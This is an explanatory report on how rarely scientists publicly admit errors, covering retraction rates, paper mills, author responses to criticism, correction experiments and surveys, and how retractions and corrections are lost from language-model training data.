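Here i₀ is the share in a starting year t₀, and g is the yearly growth rate. The estimated doubling time, ln 2 / g, was 5.6 years, so the share grew by about 13% a year. It reached 0.12% for papers published in 2021.

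Other counts give higher rates. Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2025) used Web of Science, a more selective index of journals, in *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens*. infoDOCKET's *Why retractions data could be a powerful tool for cleaning up science* (2025) quotes a rate of 0.2% for articles published in 2022, triple the rate a decade earlier.

| Papers counted | Retracted per 10,000 | Source |
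|---|---|---|
| Published 1992–2021, in OpenAlex | 3 | Venturini and colleagues |
| Published 2000–2024, in Web of Science | 11 | Zhou, Lou and colleagues |
| Published in 2021, in OpenAlex | 12 | Venturini and colleagues |
| Published in 2022, as counted by early 2025 | 20 | infoDOCKET |
| Published in 2022, in Web of Science | 41 | Zhou, Lou and colleagues |

The two long-run averages differ partly because OpenAlex lists far more works, which lowers the rate. The Web of Science count also includes 2022, the worst year so far, and leaves out most of the 1990s, when retractions were very rare. The rates for recent years will probably keep rising, since journals often take years to retract a paper.

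A rising rate doesn't necessarily mean scientists have become less honest. Venturini and colleagues could not separate changes in misconduct from changes in detection. In *Rising Retraction Rates*, Bradford quotes Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, who compares the increase to the effect of cancer screening, without which the disease seems rarer than it is.

Differences between publishers are just as hard to interpret. Oppenlaender found 4 retractions per 10,000 papers at Elsevier, 9 at Springer Nature and 27 at PLoS. Oppenlaender attributes such gaps to editorial cultures and detection strategies as well as misconduct (Retraction Watch, *Elsevier retracts the least and reinstates the most new analysis finds*, 2026).

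Journals almost certainly publish far more ordinary corrections than retractions, because a wrong unit in a table may need correcting but is no reason to withdraw the paper. The retraction databases can't provide a rate, however. Oppenlaender found only 790 corrections and 46,087 retractions in the Retraction Watch records for ten publishers, but the database isn't meant to cover corrections of minor errors. If journals corrected one paper in 200 (an invented figure), corrections would outnumber the retractions in Venturini and colleagues' data by about 17 to 1. Any such count would miss stealth corrections, which journals make without publishing a notice.

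### One publisher and the 2023 spike

Journals issued a record of more than 14,000 retraction notices in 2023, according to Zhou, Lou and colleagues. Retraction Watch told a US congressional subcommittee in April 2026 that the spike came from a single publisher. Wiley had bought Hindawi, a publisher of open-access journals, and then retracted 11,000 papers.

Many of these papers appear to have come from paper mills, businesses that produce fake manuscripts and sell authorship of them. In Oppenlaender's data, 77% of Hindawi's retractions cite concerns about peer review, the process in which other researchers assess a paper before publication. Hindawi published less than 1% of the ten publishers' papers but accounts for 25% of their retractions. Its retraction rate is 320 per 10,000 papers. Without Hindawi, the combined rate for the ten would fall from 10.8 to 8.2 per 10,000.

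The yearly totals have since fallen. Zhou, Lou and colleagues counted more than 9,000 retractions in 2024. RetractBASE, an open database of retracted and withdrawn publications, recorded 6,844 retraction notices in 2025, 18.5% fewer than the year before. The 2025 figure may be too low, because Retraction Watch told Congress that its own 2025 total would probably rise once it finished entering notices by hand.

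There is no full-year total for 2026 yet, but by August the Retraction Watch Database had passed 66,000 retractions from all years, according to the newsletter Popular Epistemology (2026). Some of these entries are actually corrections, expressions of concern or reinstatements. If they make up the same share as at Oppenlaender's ten publishers, the number of retractions is closer to 62,000.

Bulk retractions have continued on a smaller scale. The journal *Bioengineered* retracted 119 papers in October 2026 during an investigation into suspected paper mills and other problems (Retraction Watch, *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues*, 2026).

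### Misconduct, paper mills and honest error

In 2012 Ferric Fang, Grant Steen and Arturo Casadevall found that misconduct accounted for most retractions. This still seems true. Bradford reports that misconduct and other ethical violations accounted for 60% of retractions as of April 2026. Paper mills accounted for about a fifth of the retractions in health and basic life sciences between 2016 and 2025.

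In *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), the publisher MDPI sorted the 2025 retractions by their most serious problem. It attributed 43% to compromised peer review or paper mills, 23% to citation problems, such as citing irrelevant work to inflate someone's statistics, and 15% to manipulated images or data. The other 19% had other problems, so honest error was probably the main reason for fewer than one retraction in five.

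MDPI has its own reputation to protect, but another count supports its finding that fake peer review is the largest category. Zhou, Lou and colleagues attribute about 45% of retractions in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025 to fake peer review, more than 6,400 in all.

Studies of particular fields or regions find that honest error accounts for a similar share of retractions. In *Retractions in Rheumatology*, 75.3% of 381 retracted articles involved some misconduct, and 14.9% had data errors without misconduct. *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions* reports misconduct in 63.0% of retractions, honest error in 21.5%, and no identifiable reason in the remaining 15.5%.

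Some older studies found that more retractions resulted from honest error than from misconduct. *A systematic review of ENT retractions* attributes 72% of retractions in ear, nose and throat medicine to misconduct. It suggests that the older studies may have reached a different result because they relied on PubMed, an index of medical research, and on publishers' own notices.

All these shares depend on what publishers choose to disclose. Of the 10,094 retractions by the engineering society IEEE in Oppenlaender's data, 9,526 are labelled as having notices with little or no information. In *Retractions of publications in radiomics*, a study of 20 papers on the computer analysis of medical images, 11 notices used standard wording that left it unclear whether anyone had committed misconduct. According to MDPI, publishers may keep notices vague to avoid legal claims. A vague notice could hide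 fraud or make an honest author look dishonest.

### How many retractions are admissions?

Authors play little part in many bulk retractions. *Ceramics International* had retracted 56 papers by August 2026, more than 50 of them at the request of an independent expert, according to Retraction Watch's *Ceramics journal pulls dozens of papers flagged for integrity concerns* (2026).

Some retractions don't involve a known error in the research. According to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest* (2026), *Science of the Total Environment* retracted 165 papers in about the first nine months of 2026, mostly for "suspicious" changes in authorship or editors' conflicts of interest. The findings in some of those papers could be correct.

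Authors initiate a larger share of retractions when the problem is a mistake. *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis* reviewed retractions for data errors in clinical and translational research, excluding articles with explicitly identified misconduct. Authors initiated 40% of the retractions. The initiator was not identified in another 31% of the notices, so the true share could be from 40% to 71%. Some of these authors may have been required by an institution to request the retraction. Others may have asked only for a correction, which the journal then turned into a retraction.

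The strictest count of retractions that authors requested because of honest mistakes is much lower. In *Are female scientists underrepresented in self-retractions for honest error?*, Ribeiro, Mena-Chalco and colleagues (2023) examined 2,906 retractions of research articles from 2010 to 2021 that Retraction Watch had filed under "error". They excluded cases that mentioned an investigation, possible misconduct or unclear concerns about the data, then read the remaining notices. In 464 cases, or 16% of the original set, they confirmed that authors had requested the retraction solely because of an unintended mistake.

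This is 16% of retractions for error, or about 39 a year, and would be a much smaller share of all retractions. Web of Science journals published well over a million papers a year during this period, so fewer than one paper in 25,000 received such a notice. The real number is probably somewhat higher, because the screening excluded authors who reported an honest mistake if the notice also mentioned an investigation.

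The other studies can be combined into a rough check:

author-reported honest errors / papers = (retractions / papers) × (honest errors / retractions) × (author-initiated / honest errors)

If 3 in 10,000 papers are retracted, 15% to 22% of retractions are for honest error, and authors initiate 40% to 71% of those, then authors retract between one paper in about 20,000 and one in 55,000 for honest error. These would make up 6% to 15% of all retractions. The inputs come from different fields, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it is close to Ribeiro and colleagues' count.

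Retractions contain very few admissions of error. An author is more likely to admit a mistake in a correction, which amends the paper without withdrawing it, but how much more likely is unknown because there is no reliable count of corrections.

### Years of delay

Venturini and colleagues found a median delay of about two years between publication and retraction for papers from the past decade. Oppenlaender found medians ranging from 41 days at IEEE to 1,568 days, or more than four years, at PLoS, with Elsevier at 558 days and Wiley at 940. Copies saved before a paper's retraction, including those collected to train language models, would lack the retraction notice.

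Retractions for misconduct take longer than others, according to *A systematic review of ENT retractions*, probably because publishers need time to investigate. An author's request may not speed up the process. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* of 14 November 2026 mentions a case that Elsevier was still investigating a year after plagiarism allegations and an author's request for a retraction.

Journals seem to have become much faster at retracting papers. Venturini and colleagues report that the median delay between publication and retraction was about 21 years for papers published in 1992, and they see the decline since then as a sign of quicker detection. But part of the decline is unavoidable because their data end in October 2025, so the delay can't be much more than seven years for a paper published in 2018, while it could be 33 for one published in 1992. The median for recent papers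 will rise if journals retract more of them in the 2030s.

### How many flawed papers remain

According to a report quoted by infoDOCKET, people who check published papers for signs of error or fraud have found flaws in an estimated hundreds of thousands. Zhou, Lou and colleagues' collection contains 55,000 retracted papers. If "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000, journals have retracted little more than a quarter of the papers with known flaws, even if all 55,000 are among them. Some of the flaws may only need a correction.

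The number of undetected errors is much less certain. The blog post *Retraction data are still useless* (2026) puts the unreliable share of unretracted papers at anywhere from 40% to over 80%. At today's retraction rate of about 0.2%, that would mean journals retract roughly one paper for every 200 to 400 unreliable ones. But an unreliable paper may not contain a mistake that its authors could admit, because a small study can report a chance result even if its authors did everything correctly.

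Venturini and colleagues cite surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to serious misconduct. The true share is probably higher because people underreport misconduct. The survey figure is a share of scientists, not papers, so it can't be compared directly with a retraction rate.

Oransky and Retraction Watch see the low rates as a failure to correct the literature. Retraction Watch told Congress that retractions take too long and "do not happen as often as they should". Bradford reports that publishers don't always respond when Oransky or Jennifer Byrne, who investigates suspect cancer research, contacts them about a paper. Oransky told WPR (*More published research should be debunked and retracted watchdogs say*) that the most likely outcome for someone who commits scientific fraud is "a long and productive career".

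Mark Hanson, an immunologist who also studies scientific publishing, is less worried. He told Bradford that the scientific community "just moves on from bad studies and bad information" and that retractions don't achieve much. If so, later work replaces most errors without anyone publishing a notice. This is plausible for specialists, who often know which results in their field to ignore.

It is less convincing for everyone else. Byrne points out that researchers can waste time and money trying to repeat experiments that never took place. Zhou, Lou and colleagues note that many systematic reviews, which combine the results of earlier studies, have cited retracted papers. This also supports part of Hanson's argument, since a retraction notice does little good if later authors overlook it.

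Hanson wants journals to make fraud evident, but would attach an editorial note of concern to the paper instead of retracting it. Such notes could warn newcomers to a field. They would not increase the number of written admissions, because editors would write them.

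## What do scientists do when someone points out an error in their work?

Many scientists do nothing that readers can see. Authors who published in the BMJ, a British medical journal, replied to fewer than half of the serious criticisms that readers posted on its website. In a later experiment, researchers wrote to authors about 86 medical publications that had relied on retracted trials, and a year later only nine of the publications had a correction. Both figures cover only cases where someone had raised a problem, unlike the retraction rate.

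### Replies to critics

The BMJ lets readers post "rapid responses" to its papers online. Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues (2010) searched the responses to 350 research papers from October 2005 to September 2007 for substantive criticism. They defined this as a problem that could invalidate the research or make it less reliable. Readers had raised such a criticism against 105 of the papers (30%), and the authors replied in 47 of these 105 cases (45%).

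There was no sign that authors avoided the most damaging criticisms. Two editors rated each criticism as minor, moderate or major, and the average rating was the same whether or not the authors had replied. Some authors who didn't reply may never have seen the criticism, and others may have thought a web comment too unimportant to answer.

The editors also judged whether each reply dealt with the criticism fully, partly or not at all, and the critics did the same for replies to their own comments. The editors' average score was 1.4 and the critics' was 2.3, with higher scores for worse replies. If the scale ran from 1 to 3, the editors rated between 60% and 80% of the replies as full answers, and the critics at most 35%. Since fewer than half of the authors replied, 27% to 36% of the criticised papers got a full answer by the editors' ratings, and at most about 16% by the critics'. Critics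 are hard to satisfy, and editors may be too lenient towards papers their own journal chose to publish, so the true share is probably somewhere in between.

Some authors may have answered in full by showing that the critic was mistaken, so the share who admitted an error is probably lower than any of these figures.

The BMJ's editorial on the study, *Inadequate post-publication review...*, treats criticism after publication as no less important than review before it.

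*Inadequate post-publication review of medical research* also describes active debate about new papers as a sign of a healthy scientific community. Richard Horton, then editor of the Lancet, studied whether later clinical guidelines took account of points raised in letters about three trials of treatments for high blood pressure. According to *Letters to the editor in response to studies of guns*, Horton wanted to show that such letters identify important weaknesses that guideline writers should consider. Because he studied what happened to the criticism, his work helps little in counting how often scientists admit errors.

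Readers can easily miss some critiques of published articles. *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* examined 58 critiques of 39 articles. The critiques included 44 letters and 13 web comments. In seven cases, the original article was free to read but the critique was behind a paywall.

PubPeer, a website where people comment on published papers, shows criticism and any reply from the author on the same page. But a PubPeer reply rate would be hard to compare with the BMJ's, because PubPeer comments range from simple questions to accusations of faked images. An author accused of fraud may have legal reasons not to reply, even if the accusation is false.

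### Denial and partial concession

Replies can also be long without conceding anything. Clinical trial researchers are supposed to register in advance which outcomes they will measure, so that they can't later pick the ones that make a treatment look good. *COMPare* followed 58 trials whose published reports departed from those plans. The project's members wrote to the five journals that had published those reports, asking for corrections.

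The Lancet printed 16 of the 20 letters it received, mostly with replies from the trials' authors. The New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA rejected all the initial letters, so those trials' authors never had to reply in print. The BMJ published the letters online and formally corrected one trial, but not another with a similar problem.

A companion paper, also called *COMPare*, analysed the authors' replies. The authors engaged at length but often misunderstood what correct reporting required. Denial, distraction and personal criticism of the letter writers were common. The project's members were judging replies to their own letters, so they may have been harsh, like the BMJ's critics. But checking whether a report includes its registered outcomes is easier than settling most scientific disputes.

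Some authors admit the error and keep the conclusion. In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper that supporters of public spending cuts used to justify their policies. Three years later a doctoral student, Thomas Herndon, tried to reproduce the results for a class assignment and found that a key calculation included only 15 of the 20 countries it should have. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports that Reinhart and Rogoff provided their data and admitted this and other errors, but maintained their overall conclusion was sound. This was an admission about the spreadsheet but only a partial concession about the paper, so a count of admissions would have to specify which it was measuring.

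### Telling authors that they had cited retracted trials

The authors in these disputes had made the errors themselves. In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues looked for publications that had relied on 27 osteoporosis and neurology trials, all from one research group, which journals had retracted between 2016 and 2019. Admitting these errors should have been less embarrassing, because the authors had usually just trusted someone else's results.

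The researchers found 88 publications that cited the trials as evidence without mentioning the retractions. The Publication Plan's *Retracted papers* (2023) lists 70 systematic reviews and 18 clinical guidelines, both of which doctors use to choose treatments. Two researchers independently assessed the effect of removing the retracted trials and concluded that the findings of 45 publications would probably change, 39 of them substantially.

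Two publications were corrected before the experiment began. For the other 86, the researchers sent emails in late 2020 with details of the retractions, up to three times if nobody answered. They chose at random whether to email only the contact author or up to three authors, and whether to include the journal's editor.

| Stage | Publications |
|---|---|
| Cited the retracted trials | 88 |
| Researchers sent emails | 86 |
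| Someone replied | 44 |
| Corrected within a year | 9 |

About half of the recipients replied, but only 10% of the publications were corrected. Emails to three authors got a reply 62% of the time, compared with 40% for emails to the contact author alone. Copying in the editor made little difference to the reply rate. Neither step led to more corrections, but there were only nine corrections in total, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

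Publications whose findings would probably change were no more likely to be corrected than others. At least 28 of the 39 publications with substantial problems remained uncorrected, since there were only 11 corrections in total, two of them made before the emails.

The Publication Plan reports that 80% of those who replied were unsure how to proceed or did not intend to amend their papers. Some thought the publication was too old, some had no time to reanalyse the data, and some believed that removing one trial would not affect the overall result. The last reason may be right in some cases, but readers can't know unless someone publishes a reanalysis without that trial. Of the nine corrections, one was a retraction and eight were warnings. Only four of the notices were linked directly to the publication they concerned.

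These authors had done little wrong, so pride is unlikely to be the main reason they didn't act. Redoing a review takes weeks and earns almost no credit. The trial therefore suggests that a low correction rate can result from inconvenience as much as from a refusal to admit error.

*Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, by DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, reports a much larger experiment that tried to stop people from repeating the mistake. They randomly divided almost 16,000 retracted articles into two groups and sent 246,749 emails to authors who had cited articles in one of them. The emails had no detectable effect on how often researchers cited the articles over a year of follow-up. Of the 15,667 people who answered a survey question in the email, 81% had not known about any of the retractions it listed. Most authors who cite a retracted paper are probably unaware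 of the problem rather than defending a claim they know to be doubtful. The experiment measured new citations, so it can't show how many recipients corrected their old papers.

Some organisations have stopped relying on authors to act. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, now uses retraction data to find its own reviews that include retracted studies. It adds a warning to those reviews and asks their authors to revise them.

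### When the journal does not act

Authors need the journal to publish their corrections, and critics often have to wait for the journal too. In 2019, a group that included Andrew Grey raised concerns with journals about 172 papers reporting randomised trials, including unethical conduct and results that did not match the study design. According to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* (2026), Grey described the journals' response times in 2021 as "pretty slow". When editors did act, their notices appeared an average of five years after the papers were published. The Scientist's *Integrity concerns fail to slow citation of problematic papers* reports that more than 6,000 articles had cited the trials that the group examined, over 10,000 times in all.

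Some authors who ask for a correction get no answer. Ursula Bellut-Staeck, an independent researcher in Berlin, published a paper in the SCIREA Journal of Clinical Medicine in June 2025 and then noticed that it listed an institution she had left, because she had misunderstood the English word "affiliation". According to Retraction Watch's *Fed up, author issues her own retraction after journal ghosts her* (2026), the journal ignored three requests for a correction and then a request to retract the paper. When she sent another request through the submission system, the journal accepted it as a new article and asked for $460. She did not pay, and the journal offered to publish it for $99.

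On 27 November Bellut-Staeck posted her own retraction notice on Figshare, a public repository for research files. She said this complied with COPE's guidelines, but under those guidelines the editor decides whether to retract. Jodi Schneider, who studies scientific information, told Retraction Watch, "There is no such thing as 'self-retract.'" Authors can publish a statement elsewhere, but readers of the original paper may never find it unless the publisher adds a link.

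The case is a poor example of a scientist withdrawing a claim, because Bellut-Staeck still considers the paper's findings correct. The error was in the affiliation, and the publisher eventually fixed it without telling her. She wants the paper retracted because she no longer trusts the journal. But an author who found a fatal mistake in the data could have run into the same obstacle, and would have been counted among those who never corrected their errors.

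A journal can also leave an author's admission out of a retraction notice. One researcher told a journal that he could not reproduce a key finding in his study of the drug ketamine and asked to retract the paper. The journal agreed, but its notice did not give the reason, so a count of admissions in retraction notices would miss this one. In Retraction Watch's *Authors yank ketamine study, hoping it will go away without attention* (2021), the journal's editor-in-chief, Marina Picciotto, accepted responsibility for the omission.

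### Paying people to find errors

The ERROR project tries to make error checking normal by asking authors for permission first. Malte Elson and Ian Hussey of the University of Bern and Ruben Arslan of Leipzig University launched it in February 2024. They pay reviewers up to 1,000 Swiss francs to examine an influential psychology paper for mistakes in its code, statistics and citations. Bonuses for serious errors can bring the total to 2,500 francs. Authors receive 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

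By August 2024, authors had agreed to checks of only 17 of the 134 selected papers, or 13%. Few of the other authors replied. Some who did said that the data no longer existed or that they could not legally share it. These authors were not responding to a known error, so the 13% measures their willingness to be checked, which comes before admitting a mistake.

Jan Wessel, a neuroscientist at the University of Iowa, was the first author to finish the process, and he was unusually willing. He had known Elson since college and chose a paper he had written alone, so that no former student would suffer if it contained a serious error. Russell Poldrack of Stanford University reviewed it and found minor mistakes, including some values copied incorrectly from other papers. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reports that Poldrack had checked only a tenth of the papers in Wessel's literature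 review. Wessel then had trainees check the rest. They found more mistakes but also introduced some new ones.

None of the errors affected the paper's results. Wessel reported them to the journal's editor, who decided that they did not warrant a correction. Wessel also ran a simulation and estimated a 96% chance that the data still contained at least one error. His response to the criticism was very open, but it would not add to the number of published corrections.

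Arslan makes a similar offer for his own papers in *Bug Bounty Program*, promising a beer for a typo and ten euros for a coding error that changes a number in a supplement. He also promises to post a public note about every report and to seek a correction or retraction if the error is severe. Volunteers like Arslan and Wessel can show that admitting mistakes is possible, but they are a very poor sample for estimating how often scientists do it.

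### What scientists believe and what they publish

Authors may know about weaknesses in their work that their papers don't mention. Horton asked the contributors to ten papers published in the Lancet in 2000 about their studies' strengths, weaknesses and implications, then compared their answers with the published text. Only five papers had complete answers. When asked directly, contributors often admitted weaknesses that were not in the paper, according to the abstract (Peer Review Congress, *2001 Abstracts*, 2001). Those who had done less of the writing were more critical, but their criticisms were left out.

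The Loss-of-Confidence Project gives a larger, though still rough, measure of this gap. Of the 316 scientists who completed its survey, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their own published findings. Rohrer and colleagues asked each of those scientists about the case for which they felt most responsible. Only 17% of these cases were on the public record, or about 7% of all respondents. Most of the scientists who had gone public did so in a later paper, in a conference talk or on social media, none of which was directly linked to the original article.

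Of those who had lost confidence, 56% attributed it to a mistake or poor judgement by the researchers. The most common cause, at 52%, was questionable research practices, such as trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked. Those who had kept quiet could give more than one reason.

| Reason for not making it public | Share |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough | 68% |
| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
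| Concern for co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable place to publish it | 25% |
| Unsure how to explain it | 25% |
| Worry about how others would see it | 24% |

The most common reason scientists don't disclose doubts about a published result is respectable. They don't yet know that it is wrong, and retracting it too early could also mislead readers. But the paper usually presents the result with more confidence than they now have, and they could publish a short note expressing doubt without claiming to be certain.

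The survey recruited people through social media and mailing lists, mainly in psychology, and those who had lost confidence in a finding may have been more interested in taking part, so the 44% is not a reliable estimate for all scientists. Rohrer and colleagues suggest that even if authors eventually lost confidence in just 1% of empirical papers, that would be thousands of articles a year. The 1% is an assumption, but Ribeiro and colleagues could confirm only about 39 retractions a year that authors had requested because of an honest mistake.

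The open call for signed statements drew 13, although about 12% of survey respondents, some 38 people, described cases that seemed to meet its strict criteria. In two of the 13, someone else had found the problem. In one, Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine had reported that women's preference for attractive make-up rose with their testosterone levels. A colleague who wanted to use their data in a workshop questioned the statistical model. Jones and DeBruine spent a couple of days checking, found that the key effect disappeared in a better model, and immediately asked the journal to retract the paper.

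Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann found that Germans with noble-sounding surnames, such as Kaiser, were more likely to be managers. Uri Simonsohn reanalysed an expanded version of the data and overturned the result. Silberzahn and Uhlmann then wrote a commentary with him reporting the reversal. In both cases the critic could point to a specific analysis, which left much less room for argument than a general complaint about the method would have.

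Julia Strand found her own error while trying to repeat an experiment on listening. The software had added a delay to one of the two conditions, which produced the effect. The journal published a replacement article and linked the original to it, so Strand could correct the claim without a retraction. A count of retractions would not include this clear admission of error.

### How far psychologists change their minds

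A failed replication challenges a finding, even if nobody accuses its author of a mistake. McDiarmid and colleagues (2021) asked psychologists what they believed about a set of published effects before and after four large projects tried to replicate them. McDiarmid's thesis, *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (2021), reports 1,096 participants. The participants first read summaries of the original studies, then estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial.

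The researchers compared the changes with those of an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

Suppose a psychologist thinks there is a 60% chance that an effect is real, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the replication results are nine times as likely when there is no effect as when there is one, the odds should fall to 1.5 / 9, or about 0.17, and the probability to 14%. A psychologist who lowered the estimate only to 35% would have changed it too little.

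Psychologists in a study of replications moved their beliefs towards the new evidence, but by less than they should have according to the study's model. UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists’ Beliefs in New Study* (2021) reports that they were good at predicting how much their beliefs would change. The researchers found no evidence that psychologists judged replications more harshly when the results threatened their beliefs, or that a personal stake in an effect made them more stubborn.

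The shortfall could be rational, because the model assumed that participants trusted the replications, and someone who suspects that a replication was badly designed should give it less weight. The participants were also answering a survey, where changing an estimate has no consequences. Most scientists who have lost confidence in their own work don't say so publicly, so the result suggests that people find it easier to change their minds than to announce it.

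### Does admitting an error damage a reputation?

Fear of looking incompetent is an obvious reason to keep quiet about an error. Fetterman and Sassenberg tested this fear by giving their scenario of a failed replication to 281 published scientists. Half imagined that the finding was their own and predicted what other scientists would think. The others imagined that it was another scientist's and gave their own opinion. Both groups rated the damage to the author's reputation from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more damage.

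| Whose finding failed to replicate | Author admitted being wrong | Author defended the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Another scientist's | 2.09 | 2.38 |

Scientists judged a colleague who admitted being wrong more favourably than one who didn't, by 0.29 points, or about half a standard deviation, which is a moderate effect. But when they imagined themselves in that position, they expected an admission to make almost no difference. Fetterman and Sassenberg also conclude that scientists overestimate the damage from a failed replication, because the scores in the first row are much higher than those in the second.

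The second conclusion is weaker than the first because participants predicted other people's opinions in one condition and reported their own in the other. Many people think they are more forgiving than their colleagues, so the scientists might have predicted their colleagues' opinions correctly but misjudged their own. The finding that admitting the error helps doesn't have this problem, because everyone in the second row reported their own opinion. The benefit could still be smaller in practice, when the reader is a rival or a member of a hiring committee.

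Other research suggests that the fear has some basis. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* says that concerns about reputation may be well-founded, and cites a survey in which Americans rated a researcher before and after learning of a failed replication. In experiments from the 1970s, people who gave way in a brief argument lost standing with onlookers but gained it with the person who had persuaded them. Fetterman and Sassenberg point out that these people had given in easily.

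Once a replication has publicly failed, the scientist's reputation has already suffered, and admitting the error seems to reduce the damage. If only the scientist knows about the error, an admission would show honesty but also reveal the mistake. Fetterman and Sassenberg did not test this second situation, which most of the scientists who had stayed silent in the Loss-of-Confidence survey faced. Only about a quarter of the silent scientists cited worry about how others would see an admission, far fewer than said they weren't sure enough, but people may also be reluctant to admit that they kept quiet to protect their reputation.

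## How much of this writing reaches a language model's training text?

Much of this writing reaches the training text, but usually in its finished form, after the writers have removed their mistakes. Web pages are the largest part of most documented training sets, and comment sections and forums make up about 8% of one cleaned web collection. Developers usually leave out Wikipedia's talk pages and edit histories. One large collection of scientific papers contains thousands of retracted papers, mostly with no mention of the retraction.

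### What a training set contains

Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The open model Olmo 3 has unusually detailed documentation. Its main pretraining set has 5.93 trillion tokens, mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages (*Olmo 3*, 2025). *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) give comparable figures for two newer models.

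| Type of text | Olmo 3 | A.X K2, first stage | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 76.1% | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Scientific and academic text | 14.4% | 16.7% | 23.9% |
| Code | 6.9% | 8.6% | 35.5% |
| Other | 2.6% | 4.8% | 0.7% |

Beam's developers classed technical web pages as science or code, so the model's actual share of web text is higher than 40%. Still, code makes up a far larger share of its training text than of Olmo 3's. The web share of A.X K2's training text also fell, to 26% in its second, shorter stage. The share was much higher, about 80%, for the small research model in *OPEN-1B* (2026).

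Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply only 0.04% of Olmo 3's training tokens, and the data has no separate category for other books. These models are all open, and the strongest commercial models may train on a different mix of text.

Estimating how much arguing a model reads requires dividing web pages into narrower types. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a cleaned 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl into 24 types of page. A large language model labelled examples, and a much smaller model trained on those labels labelled the rest. The two models agreed on about 92% of the pages that the large model had labelled with confidence.

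They also measured how the mix changes when developers keep only the pages that an automatic quality filter scores highly. One common filter, FineWeb-Edu, scores pages on their educational value. Another, DCLM, scores them on how closely they resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

| Type of page | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
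| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Reference articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Question-and-answer pages | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

People challenge each other most openly in comment sections and forums. DCLM raises the share of text from these sources by about half, while FineWeb-Edu cuts it by almost half. DCLM may keep more forum text because its examples of good text include answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Olmo 3's developers trained their own filter on the same kinds of examples, plus logs of real conversations with chatbots.

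The 8.3% is a rough figure for public argument. Wettig and colleagues gave each page only one label, so they would count a long quarrel under a news story as news if the story was more prominent. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues found that most Reddit comments are not arguments.

### What crawling and filtering remove

Most web text is removed before training. Olmo 3's developers began with 252.6 billion documents. Filtering out spam, very short pages and non-English text left 38.8 billion, and removing copies left 9.7 billion. Beam's English web text shrank from 100.8 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion. Much of the removed text was repetition or junk, so the 93% drop in tokens does not mean that 93% of admissions were lost. But filtering and removing copies can also separate an error from its correction.

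Wikipedia's article text and talk pages are already separate before any filtering. *Wikimedia data for AI* (Johnson, Kaffee and Redi, 2024) lists a standard, ready-made dataset of article text, which people downloaded more than 100,000 times in August 2024. Talk pages are available only as raw files and in occasional research datasets. A developer who uses the standard dataset gets the fenugreek page with the wording that won the dispute, "a" or "an", but none of the messages in which an editor admitted breaking the policy.

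*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, is an exception. It includes talk pages from the English-language wikis, though only the latest version of each page. It also includes British parliamentary debates, so it should contain some of the points of order in which MPs correct themselves aloud.

A crawler saves a page as it is on the day of the visit, so a false post that was already deleted leaves no trace in the archive. If the crawler visits before the deletion, the archive keeps the false post but has no record of the deletion. Timing matters in the same way for articles that are edited without notice.

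Removing near-identical documents can help or hurt a correction's chances of reaching the training text. When Olmo 3's developers found a group of near-copies, they kept the one with the latest crawl date. For a news article, this is probably the corrected version, with its correction notice if the newspaper published one. However, they first split the collection into 32 parts and looked for near-copies only within each part. If they assigned documents to parts at random, two versions of an article would usually end up in different parts, and both could remain in the training text.

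Training text omits different parts of programmers' discussions depending on the site. *The Common Pile v0.1* keeps each question from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, together with its answers and all their comments. The training text can therefore include a warning about an infinite loop below code that no longer has one. The collection also contains comments from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but only as first posted, without later edits. If someone quietly fixed a false statement there, the training text has only the false statement. A later reply saying "sorry, my mistake" would still appear, because the replies stay together in one document.

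### Retracted papers without their retractions

The best measurement of lost corrections comes from scientific papers. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) checked whether 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022 were in peS2o, an open collection of papers for training language models. It found about 12,229 of them, or roughly one in three. For health and biology, the share was 48%.

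In a sample of 145 of these retracted papers, 115 (79%) had no mention of their retraction anywhere in peS2o, so a model could not learn from peS2o that those 115 were unreliable. One likely reason is that peS2o's developers removed papers that were too short, and a retraction notice is often a separate document of a paragraph or two. They also removed almost all reference lists, where a later author might have marked a paper as retracted. Only 3 of 3,001 papers checked still had a reference list.

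About 2,570 of the retracted papers would then have some mention of the retraction. If 6% to 15% of these retractions came from authors reporting an honest mistake, as seems to be true of retractions in general, only 150 to 390 retractions in the whole collection would be authors' own corrections. Even that estimate is high, because the mention might not say who asked for the retraction.

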